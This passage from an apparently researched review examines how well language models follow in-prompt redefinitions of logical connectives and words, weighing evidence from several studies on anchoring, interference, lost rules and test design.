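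| How the prompt introduced the new meaning | New meaning used |
|---|---|
| With an instruction to ignore any newly created rule | 59.7% |
| As part of a language game | 71.7% |
| As part of a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5% |
| As a plain dictionary entry | 82.0% |
| With an instruction to use it even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84.5% |

The framing affected the models' answers, but much less than it should have. Seven of the nine models used the new meaning more than half the time even when the prompt told them to ignore it. This error is the opposite of semantic override, because the models should have kept the usual meaning.

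The instruction to ignore the new meaning is a little strange, though, because it comes just before a flat statement that the word means "apple", and the purpose of that statement may be unclear. Replacing "means" with "may mean", a more natural way to signal doubt, lowered the average across all framings from 75.1% to 57.3%. The drop was larger in sentences that suited the usual meaning, such as one about employment, than in sentences that suited the new one. The models were therefore using the sentence to help decide whether to accept the definition, as a careful translator would.

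In their translation task, Wu, Court and Elsner found that larger models used the new meaning more often than smaller ones in all four model families they could compare. By contrast, larger models from 2022 and earlier followed redefinitions less often than smaller ones on the Redefine task. In the translation task, the greater risk with a larger model is that it accepts a definition it should question.

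The source of a false statement also seems to affect how readily models object to it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when a user stated something false, models often mixed agreement with disagreement, which made their corrections hard to notice. They also objected less when the prompt attributed the false statement to a textbook than to a friend. A model might therefore be less likely to question a faulty description of a NAND gate if it appears to come from official documentation, where a mistake could do the most damage.

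### Errors in the reported results

The figures in the study by Thota and colleagues do not agree with each other. They report overall accuracy of 90% for Claude, 90% for GPT and 80% for Gemini. They also list ten prompts on which at least one model failed or gave an incomplete answer. One can count the correct responses in several ways:

| Basis for the count | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
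| Reported overall accuracy | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Sum of the family scores | 28 | 28 | 24 |
| All prompts except listed failures | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| The same, with partly correct answers as failures | 26 | 26 | 21 |

Gemini's accuracy is therefore between 70% and 80%, depending on which count is used. The family scores also conflict with some of the listed failures. All three models failed both flip-flop prompts, which lack necessary details, but GPT has a perfect score on missing information and Claude on ambiguous hardware terms.

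The breakdown by type of error has similar problems. Each model's shares should add up to 100%, but they add up to 33.3% for Claude, 66.6% for GPT and 100% for Gemini. The breakdown also lists 0% assumption injection for Claude and GPT, although both made unstated assumptions on the two flip-flop prompts.

These discrepancies affect the study's main claims. Thota and colleagues call semantic override the most common type of failure, but only 3 of the 14 outright failures in their list are semantic overrides, and 7 are unstated assumptions. They also write that all three models did worst on redefinitions, but GPT did slightly worse on ambiguous hardware terms, and Claude and Gemini did as badly on missing information as on redefinitions.

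Turing, which works with AI labs, sponsored the research and provided the platform on which the researchers compared the models. Such a company could benefit from evidence that models need more testing. But the discrepancies don't consistently make the models look worse, so they more likely come from carelessness than bias.

The individual answers are more reliable than the totals. In them, GPT and Gemini each ignored an explicit redefinition in a two-line algebra problem at least once, but we can't tell from these answers how often this happens.

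### Tests on newer models

A search of research preprints, which did not cover news articles or company websites, found no study that redefines AND, OR or a logic gate in the prompt for models released after these three. Marinov and colleagues swapped AND and OR in their program test, but they used older open models and hardly tested that part of the swap. Zhang's physics test never stated the changed laws. Bao and colleagues came closer to this kind of study by testing stated readings of "not".

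The best evidence on redefinitions in general comes from *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, November 2026), which tested three recent models on the 1,244 Redefine items, including the question about the first digit of π. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, all but two or three. GPT-5.6-terra scored 95.0%. Without the redefinitions, both models gave the usual answer about 98% of the time, so their success came from following the prompt.

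For comparison, the largest PaLM model scored 44.1% in 2022, although the scoring was different. Redefine has been public for years, so some of its items may be in the newer models' training data. That can't fully explain the higher scores, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is also recent, scored only 63.0%. Following a simple redefinition is therefore close to a solved problem for the strongest of these models, but not for every model in use.

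Longer documents are harder for models. Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6-terra 1,500 questions about terms in commercial contracts, including extra questions that they expected to be difficult. Adding the contract's definition to the prompt raised accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%, correcting 163 answers but making 83 correct ones wrong. Some of the remaining errors may come from the questions, because another model wrote the answer key, and one of the researchers checked nine contract questions and found six faulty. Those nine were not a random sample, so the overall share of faulty questions is unknown.

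The same study is also relevant to assumption injection. The researchers gave some common words special meanings in invented vocabularies for a restaurant group and a trading desk, then withheld the definitions. GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of the questions about these words wrong, compared with 4.2% for words with their usual meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2% wrong and often repeated the same wrong answer when asked again. Its stated confidence in its answers about these words predicted whether they were right no better than chance. However, the questions were multiple-choice, so the models could not ask for the missing definition.

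The closest test of logic itself on newer models is by Andrieu and Sileo, who changed the rules for moving between possible situations. In one of their problems, a signal is active in the current situation, and the model must decide whether every situation reachable from here can lead to one where the signal is active. If the prompt states that every move can be reversed, the answer is yes, because one can always come back. If it states instead that any two moves in a row can be replaced by a single move, the answer is no, because there may be no way back.

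On 80 pairs of this kind, five models that had to answer immediately got between 0% and 56.2% of the pairs right. GPT-5.6-terra, which did so well on Redefine, got 3.8%. A model that always gave the same answer for each rule, ignoring the rest of the problem, would have scored 50%. As on the problems about objects, DeepSeek V4 Flash improved greatly with its reasoning mode on, from 1.2% to 91.2%.

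In a smaller trial with 50 pairs, Andrieu and Sileo also compared ways of stating the rule. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-terra got 38% of the pairs right when the prompt used the standard name for a property, such as "symmetric", but only 6% when the prompt defined the property. The other two models in the trial did slightly better with the definition, so the effect isn't general.

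## What adaptation rates show about following rules

A low adaptation rate can have several causes. Suppose a prompt swaps AND and OR, and a model still answers as if AND had its default meaning. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The model has no rule for AND. It has learned which words usually appear near AND, but not how the truth of the whole statement depends on the parts.
- The model has the rule and has taken in the swap, but the default meaning still determines its answer.
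- The model treats the swap as a mistake, or as contradicting the rest of the prompt, and answers the question that the user probably meant to ask.
- The model accepts the swap but loses track of it over several steps.

These explanations make different predictions about the checks and controls that researchers have used:

| Explanation | Comprehension check | Worked examples | Unfamiliar symbols | Longer problems |
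|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule for the connective | Fails | Help only where copying is enough | Fails about as often | Fails at every length |
| Default meaning wins | Passes | Help by supporting the new meaning | Mostly succeeds | More chances for the old meaning to return |
| Prompt looks mistaken | Passes, perhaps with an objection | Help if they confirm the change | Mostly succeeds | No clear effect |
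| Rule gets lost | Passes | Help if they show every step | Fails about as often | Accuracy falls with length |

The second and third rows are hard to tell apart, but a tester could separate them by adding a sentence to the prompt confirming that the change is deliberate. This should help a lot if the model mistakes the new definition for an error, but much less if the old meaning outweighs the new one. A model can also fail for different reasons on different items, so an average rate may reflect several causes.

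### Do models have a rule for AND?

Some very small models apparently don't learn the meanings of logical connectives. Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021), in *AND does not mean OR*, trained networks with fewer than 600,000 parameters only on formulas of propositional logic. The formulas used five interchangeable symbols each for AND, OR and NOT. A network that had learned the meanings should represent the five AND symbols as more similar to each other than to the OR symbols.

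The researchers compared four kinds of training text:

1. any well-formed formulas
2. only formulas that can be true, which rules out "A AND NOT A"
3. short formulas that are true in some chosen situations and false in others
4. formulas followed by the truth value of each variable

The networks easily separated NOT from the other connectives, probably because NOT applies to one statement instead of two. But only one network, trained on the fourth kind of text, completely separated AND from OR.

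Some of these failures were unavoidable. In the first kind of text, AND and OR appear in the same positions, so nothing shows which symbols belong together. The second kind adds only a faint clue by leaving out formulas such as "A AND NOT A". Even the networks trained without this restriction rarely wrote such formulas; at least 97% of their well-formed output could be true.

Ordinary text has many more clues, such as "both" before "and" or "either" before "or". Traylor and colleagues examined only how the networks represent each symbol on its own. They acknowledge that a network might distinguish AND from OR at a later stage of processing. Their study shows that learning to predict text doesn't guarantee that a network learns a rule for AND, but the study is weak evidence about large models. Rao and colleagues' results with invented connectives suggest that larger models can usually apply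 a truth table when the prompt supplies one.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Inference*, are more doubtful about large models. They tested eight models on inferences from a single statement containing "all", "no" or "some", and concluded that the models lack "robust operator grounding", a stable link between such words and their formal definitions. In one task, the prompt gives a statement as true, and the model has to judge whether another statement is true, false or undetermined. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.1% overall, but its errors follow a striking pattern:

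| Given as true | Statement to judge | o3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All S are P | No S are P | 22.8% |
| All S are P | Some S are P | 38.0% |
| No S are P | All S are P | 35.6% |
| No S are P | Some S are not P | 28.6% |
| The eight other combinations | | 98.8–100% |

The four low scores occur in exactly the cases where the answer depends on whether any S exist. Modern logic counts "all unicorns are white" as true if there are no unicorns, but "some unicorns are white" as false, so the second statement doesn't follow from the first. Traditional logic assumes that there are some unicorns, so the second statement does follow. Jiang and colleagues scored the answers by the traditional assumption, although their prompt mentioned only "classical categorical logic". Under the modern rule, the right answer in all four cases is "undetermined", which they report o3 tended to choose. Its scores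 were therefore probably low mostly because it used the modern rule, rather than because it followed no rule at all.

However, o3 did not use the modern rule consistently. When asked to convert "All S are P" into a statement about P, it answered "Some P are S" 96.8% of the time, which also assumes that some S exist. The word "conversion" comes from traditional logic, so it may have led o3 to use the traditional rules.

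The answer key may also explain one very low score for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model scored 98.4% on the tasks that involve rewriting statements, but 10% on the 50 items that ask for the contrapositive of "No S are P". A contrapositive exchanges the two terms and replaces each with its opposite. In the key, these items have no valid answer, but steps that count as valid elsewhere in the benchmark lead to one. "No S are P" implies "All S are non-P", which implies "Some non-P are S", which implies "Some non-P are not non-S". If Gemini gave this answer, it was marked wrong for a sound inference.

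The weaker models are more likely to be missing a rule. Llama 3.1 8B got 0% on all four combinations where the answer was "undetermined" under either kind of logic. Models with about 70 billion parameters also did badly on contrapositives at first, but adding a definition of the operation raised their accuracy by 48 points, and an example added another 26. A model that didn't understand "all" and "not" could hardly have gained so much from a definition, so these models probably failed partly because they didn't know which operation the prompt meant.

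### Interference inside the network

If the default meaning wins, the model should have the right rule but let something else influence the answer. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found this kind of interference in ten models. They used syllogisms whose conclusions were either true or false in the real world. One valid syllogism with a false conclusion is "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" (valid on the traditional assumption that there are canines). These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

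| Argument | Conclusion in the real world | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100% |

The researchers measure the influence of belief by averaging two gaps in accuracy. Accuracy is 39 points higher on valid arguments when the conclusion is true, and about 31 points higher on invalid arguments when the conclusion is false, for an average of 35 points. Chain-of-thought reasoning reduced this average to about 10 points for this model, and from 21 points to about 1 for Qwen3-14B.

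Even without a chain of thought, logical form affected Qwen2.5-32B's answers more than the truth of the conclusion did. When the conclusion was true, the model called 100% of valid arguments valid, but only 32.5% of invalid ones. When the conclusion was false, it called 60.9% of valid arguments valid and 2% of invalid ones. A model that judged arguments only by whether it believed the conclusion would have shown no difference between valid and invalid arguments within each group.

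Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked at activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. They averaged the activations for arguments the model classified as valid and subtracted the average for those it classified as invalid. The difference is a direction in activation space that represents "valid" as opposed to "invalid". They found a direction for "true" in the same way, using single statements.

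The two directions were quite similar. Their similarity was between 0.53 and 0.64 in the two main models, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The researchers also compared the "valid" direction with those for two other yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a request is harmless. These similarities were at most 0.13, so the overlap isn't just a general direction for "yes".

The overlap also affected the models' answers. Adding the "true" direction to the activations could make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the "valid" direction could make it call a false statement true. Models whose two directions were more similar also showed larger effects of belief. Adjusting the activations to separate the directions reduced the effect of belief and raised accuracy.

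This is good evidence that a model can have a logical rule and still answer wrongly because of interference. But the interference here comes from stored facts, and the meaning of "all" stays the same, so interference may work differently when a prompt redefines AND. Changing the activations worked only in the later layers, close to the answer, so the change may affect the final choice more than the reasoning.

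Researchers could adapt the method to redefinitions by looking for one direction that represents the result under the default meaning of AND and another that represents the result under the new meaning. If the network computes both results, strengthening the direction for the new meaning should raise the adaptation rate. If the network has no rule for the new meaning, researchers should not find a direction for it.

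### Treating the prompt as a mistake

Reasoning models sometimes recognise an unusual condition and then explain it away. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer works. In their version of the Fibonacci puzzle, which asks how fast a rabbit population grows, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the population stays the same. A reasoning model changed the condition to "temporarily infertile" and solved the usual puzzle. Another prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model called this a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

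The researchers measured separately whether a model's early reasoning reflected the altered condition, with another language model as the judge. They then calculated accuracy only for the attempts that passed this check. The table compares Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on it:

| Problems | Model | Recognised the condition | Correct when recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 from the AIME competition | Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | 59% |
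| 34 from the AIME competition | QwQ-32B | 82% | 49% |
| 50 from the MATH500 collection | Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 56% |
| 50 from the MATH500 collection | QwQ-32B | 71% | 48% |

QwQ recognised the condition at least as often as the other model but then used it less. The differences are only slightly larger than the margins of error, so they don't show that training a model to reason makes it less likely to apply a stated condition. The table does show that both models often failed after passing a kind of comprehension check. Some of these failures could be ordinary mathematical mistakes, since even the altered problems aren't all easy.

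It is also reasonable to suspect an error when a famous puzzle contains one odd word, or when a prompt swaps AND and OR after several examples with the ordinary meanings. Correcting the user's apparent mistake is an attempt to help, though the model should mention the correction.

In their experiment with "letter" and "mouse", Goworek and Dubossarsky also tried sentences that put one word in the other's place. After the model was told to read "letter" as "mouse", a sentence consistent with the instruction, such as "The letter eats crumbs", hardly changed its preference for the new word. But a sentence that used "mouse" where "letter" belonged, implying the opposite redefinition, reversed the preference. Without the instruction, neither kind of sentence had much effect. The researchers suggest that the model treats a redefinition as evidence about what the words mean, which later sentences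 can revise.

On this view, a low adaptation rate may come from weak or conflicting evidence in the prompt. But the experiment doesn't show that the model regarded anything as a mistake. Part of the effect might have a simpler explanation, which is that words become more probable because they appeared earlier in the prompt.

### Losing the rule over many steps

Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC*, tested rule-following on problems where symbols have no default meaning. The study appeared in 2026, but its models date from spring 2025 or earlier. Each prompt contains a newly invented grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and asks whether the grammar can produce a particular string. A tiny example has these rules:

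> S → X Y, X → Y Z, Y → t1, Z → t2

Starting from S and replacing each letter according to the rules gives only "t1 t2 t1", so the right answer for "t2 t1 t1" is no. The real grammars have up to 500 rules like the first two, and the strings have up to 50 symbols.

Most of the eight models did well on small grammars and short strings, so they could use rules they had never seen. Accuracy then fell steeply, usually between 5 and 15 symbols, and on the largest grammars every model was at or below chance. Overall, o3 scored 70.4%, o4-mini 59.2% and GPT-4.1 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

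The models' written reasoning suggests that they often stopped following the rules. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the three GPT-4.1 models' answers into those that worked through the rules and those that relied on a rough guess. As the strings got longer, the models quickly shifted from applying the rules to guessing. They also wrote less, even though a standard method for solving the problem takes about eight times as many steps when the string doubles in length. Their reasoning peaked at around a tenth of the length limit, so they had plenty of room to continue.

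A model can fail to follow a rule by making occasional mistakes that accumulate as it applies the rule, or by no longer applying the rule at all. If mistakes are accumulating, the reasoning should keep getting longer as the problems get longer, and checking each step should help. If the model has stopped applying the rule, the reasoning should get shorter, as it did here. OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the only evidence for those two models is how much they wrote.

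RELIC's problems also require a search through many ways of dividing the string, while a formula with a redefined AND can be worked out from the inside out, so a model may handle much longer formulas than strings. But accuracy in RELIC fell to chance even though no old meanings could interfere. Similarly, in the longest programs tested by Thimmaiah and colleagues, rare symbols hurt performance almost as much as swapped operators. A low score on a long problem is therefore poor evidence of anchoring unless the test includes a version with unfamiliar symbols.

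A model can also drift back to the old solution gradually. Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In wrong answers from reasoning models, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution rose as the reasoning went on. Accuracy dropped sharply once this share passed about 40%. In these cases, the model seems to lose track of the new condition because it keeps returning to the familiar solution, which combines two of the four explanations.

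But length does not always make interference worse. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* compared accuracy on arguments whose conclusions agree with common knowledge and arguments whose conclusions contradict it. Adding intermediate steps hardly changed the gap. The form of the argument mattered much more. The gap was minimal for "if A then B; A; therefore B" but about 32 points for "A or B; not A; therefore B". Another form that uses negation also had a gap of more than 30 points. The arguments had at most nine steps, so this result doesn't rule out a collapse like the one Petty and colleagues found in much longer tasks.

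### Lapses in people

People also let their beliefs affect their logical reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues gave people and language models problems with the same logical structure but different content. Some described realistic situations, some contradicted common knowledge, and some used nonsense words. Both groups generally reasoned more accurately when the content fitted their beliefs, according to the caption of EurekAlert!'s *Reasoning test expamples*, a figure from the study. Bertolazzi and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which people often accepted invalid syllogisms because the conclusions were plausible.

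Psychologists do not usually conclude from such errors that people have no logical rules. A French visitor to Britain may look the wrong way before crossing the road despite knowing which side the cars drive on. A lapse shows that a rule did not control behaviour on that occasion. It would be inconsistent to treat the same kind of error as proof that a language model has no rule.

But this defence can't excuse every failure. If any wrong answer can count as a lapse, no result could show that a rule is missing. A lapse should be occasional, become rarer with more time or help, and be easy to correct once pointed out. GPT-4's errors in base nine fit this description fairly well, because it passed most of the comprehension checks and its sums improved greatly when it was given worked examples. An adaptation rate below 5%, as in Yan and colleagues' swap test, suggests a systematic cause rather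 than a series of lapses. That cause could be a missing rule, but it could also be a consistent decision to leave the markers alone.

Similar errors can have different causes in people and in models. People don't always struggle with unusual definitions. Human agreement was perfect on a sample of the Redefine items, though these were much simpler than most syllogisms.

### Asking the model to state the conflict first

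If interference is the problem, making the model identify the conflict before it reasons might help. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* tested this with a method called Flag & Reason. The model first answers a separate question about whether a statement in the problem, such as the conclusion, is true in the real world. It then judges whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

The researchers tested 11 models on six sets of problems. With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, average accuracy was 72% when the content agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it did not. Flag & Reason halved this 14-point gap and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. GPT-4o improved the most, by about 7 points.

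The improvement disappeared when the researchers put both questions in a single prompt. They suggest that the separate first step keeps the model's knowledge apart from the rules of the problem. An analysis of the written reasoning fits this idea. Without the first step, the sentences that most influenced the answer were often recalled facts or expressions of uncertainty, whereas with it they were more often plans or steps in the reasoning.

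The extra turn might also help for another reason, such as letting the model process the problem a second time. A control that begins with an unrelated question would show how much of the improvement depends on stating the conflict.

The result is consistent with two explanations: the model relies on stored knowledge over the premises, or it treats the premises as a mistake. It fits less well with the explanation that the model lacks the logical rule, because asking whether pigs can fly gives it no information about logic. However, the connectives kept their ordinary meanings in these problems. To try the method on a swap of AND and OR, a tester could first ask the model what AND usually means and whether the prompt gives it the same meaning, then ask the test question after it answers.

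### Can a high rate come from something other than the rule?

A high adaptation rate can also mislead. The 40–50% rate that Yan and colleagues got with a worked rewriting could have come from exchanging two labels, without any use of their new meanings. True-or-false questions don't have this problem, but they have another one. Suppose a prompt redefines AND as OR and asks about "A AND B". The correct answers and three wrong ways of answering look like this:

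| Way of answering | Both true | Only A true | Only B true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New definition | true | true | true | false |
| Default meaning | true | false | false | false |
| Opposite of the default | false | true | true | true |
| Always "true" | true | true | true | true |

The two middle columns are the discriminating items. A program that always gives the opposite of the usual answer scores 100% on them, and so does one that always answers "true". Discriminating items are the right ones for measuring anchoring, but a high score on them doesn't by itself show that a model is using the new definition. To show that, the tester also needs the two outer columns, where the opposite-answer program gets everything wrong.

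Questions about logical laws can have the same problem. Every equivalence that uses only AND, OR and NOT still holds after a full swap of AND and OR, so a model that ignores the swap would get all such questions right. For example, "NOT (A AND B)" is still equivalent to "(NOT A) OR (NOT B)". Inferences are more useful. Normally "A AND B" implies A, but after the swap it doesn't, because "A AND B" is then true even if only B is true. Similarly, "A OR NOT A" changes from always true to always false.

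A model could pass all these tests by translating each redefined AND into OR and then reasoning as usual. This kind of label substitution is legitimate, as it was for models running programs with swapped operators. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high scores on those programs are much better evidence of rule-following than a high score on Redefine, because a model can sometimes find the answer to a Redefine question by copying a digit from the prompt.

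A tester who wants to rule out an exchange of familiar labels can define a connective with no familiar equivalent. A connective that joins three statements has eight rows in its truth table, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables, and most of them have no name. The tester can choose one at random, give it in the prompt, and ask about all eight rows. A program that guesses at random would get every row right about once in 256 attempts on average.

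The tester can then change one row of the table and ask the same eight questions again. If the model's answer changes for that row and stays the same for the other seven, the model is using the definition in the prompt. This would test only whether the model can look up a row, so the tester would also need longer formulas in which the result of one lookup becomes an input to the next.
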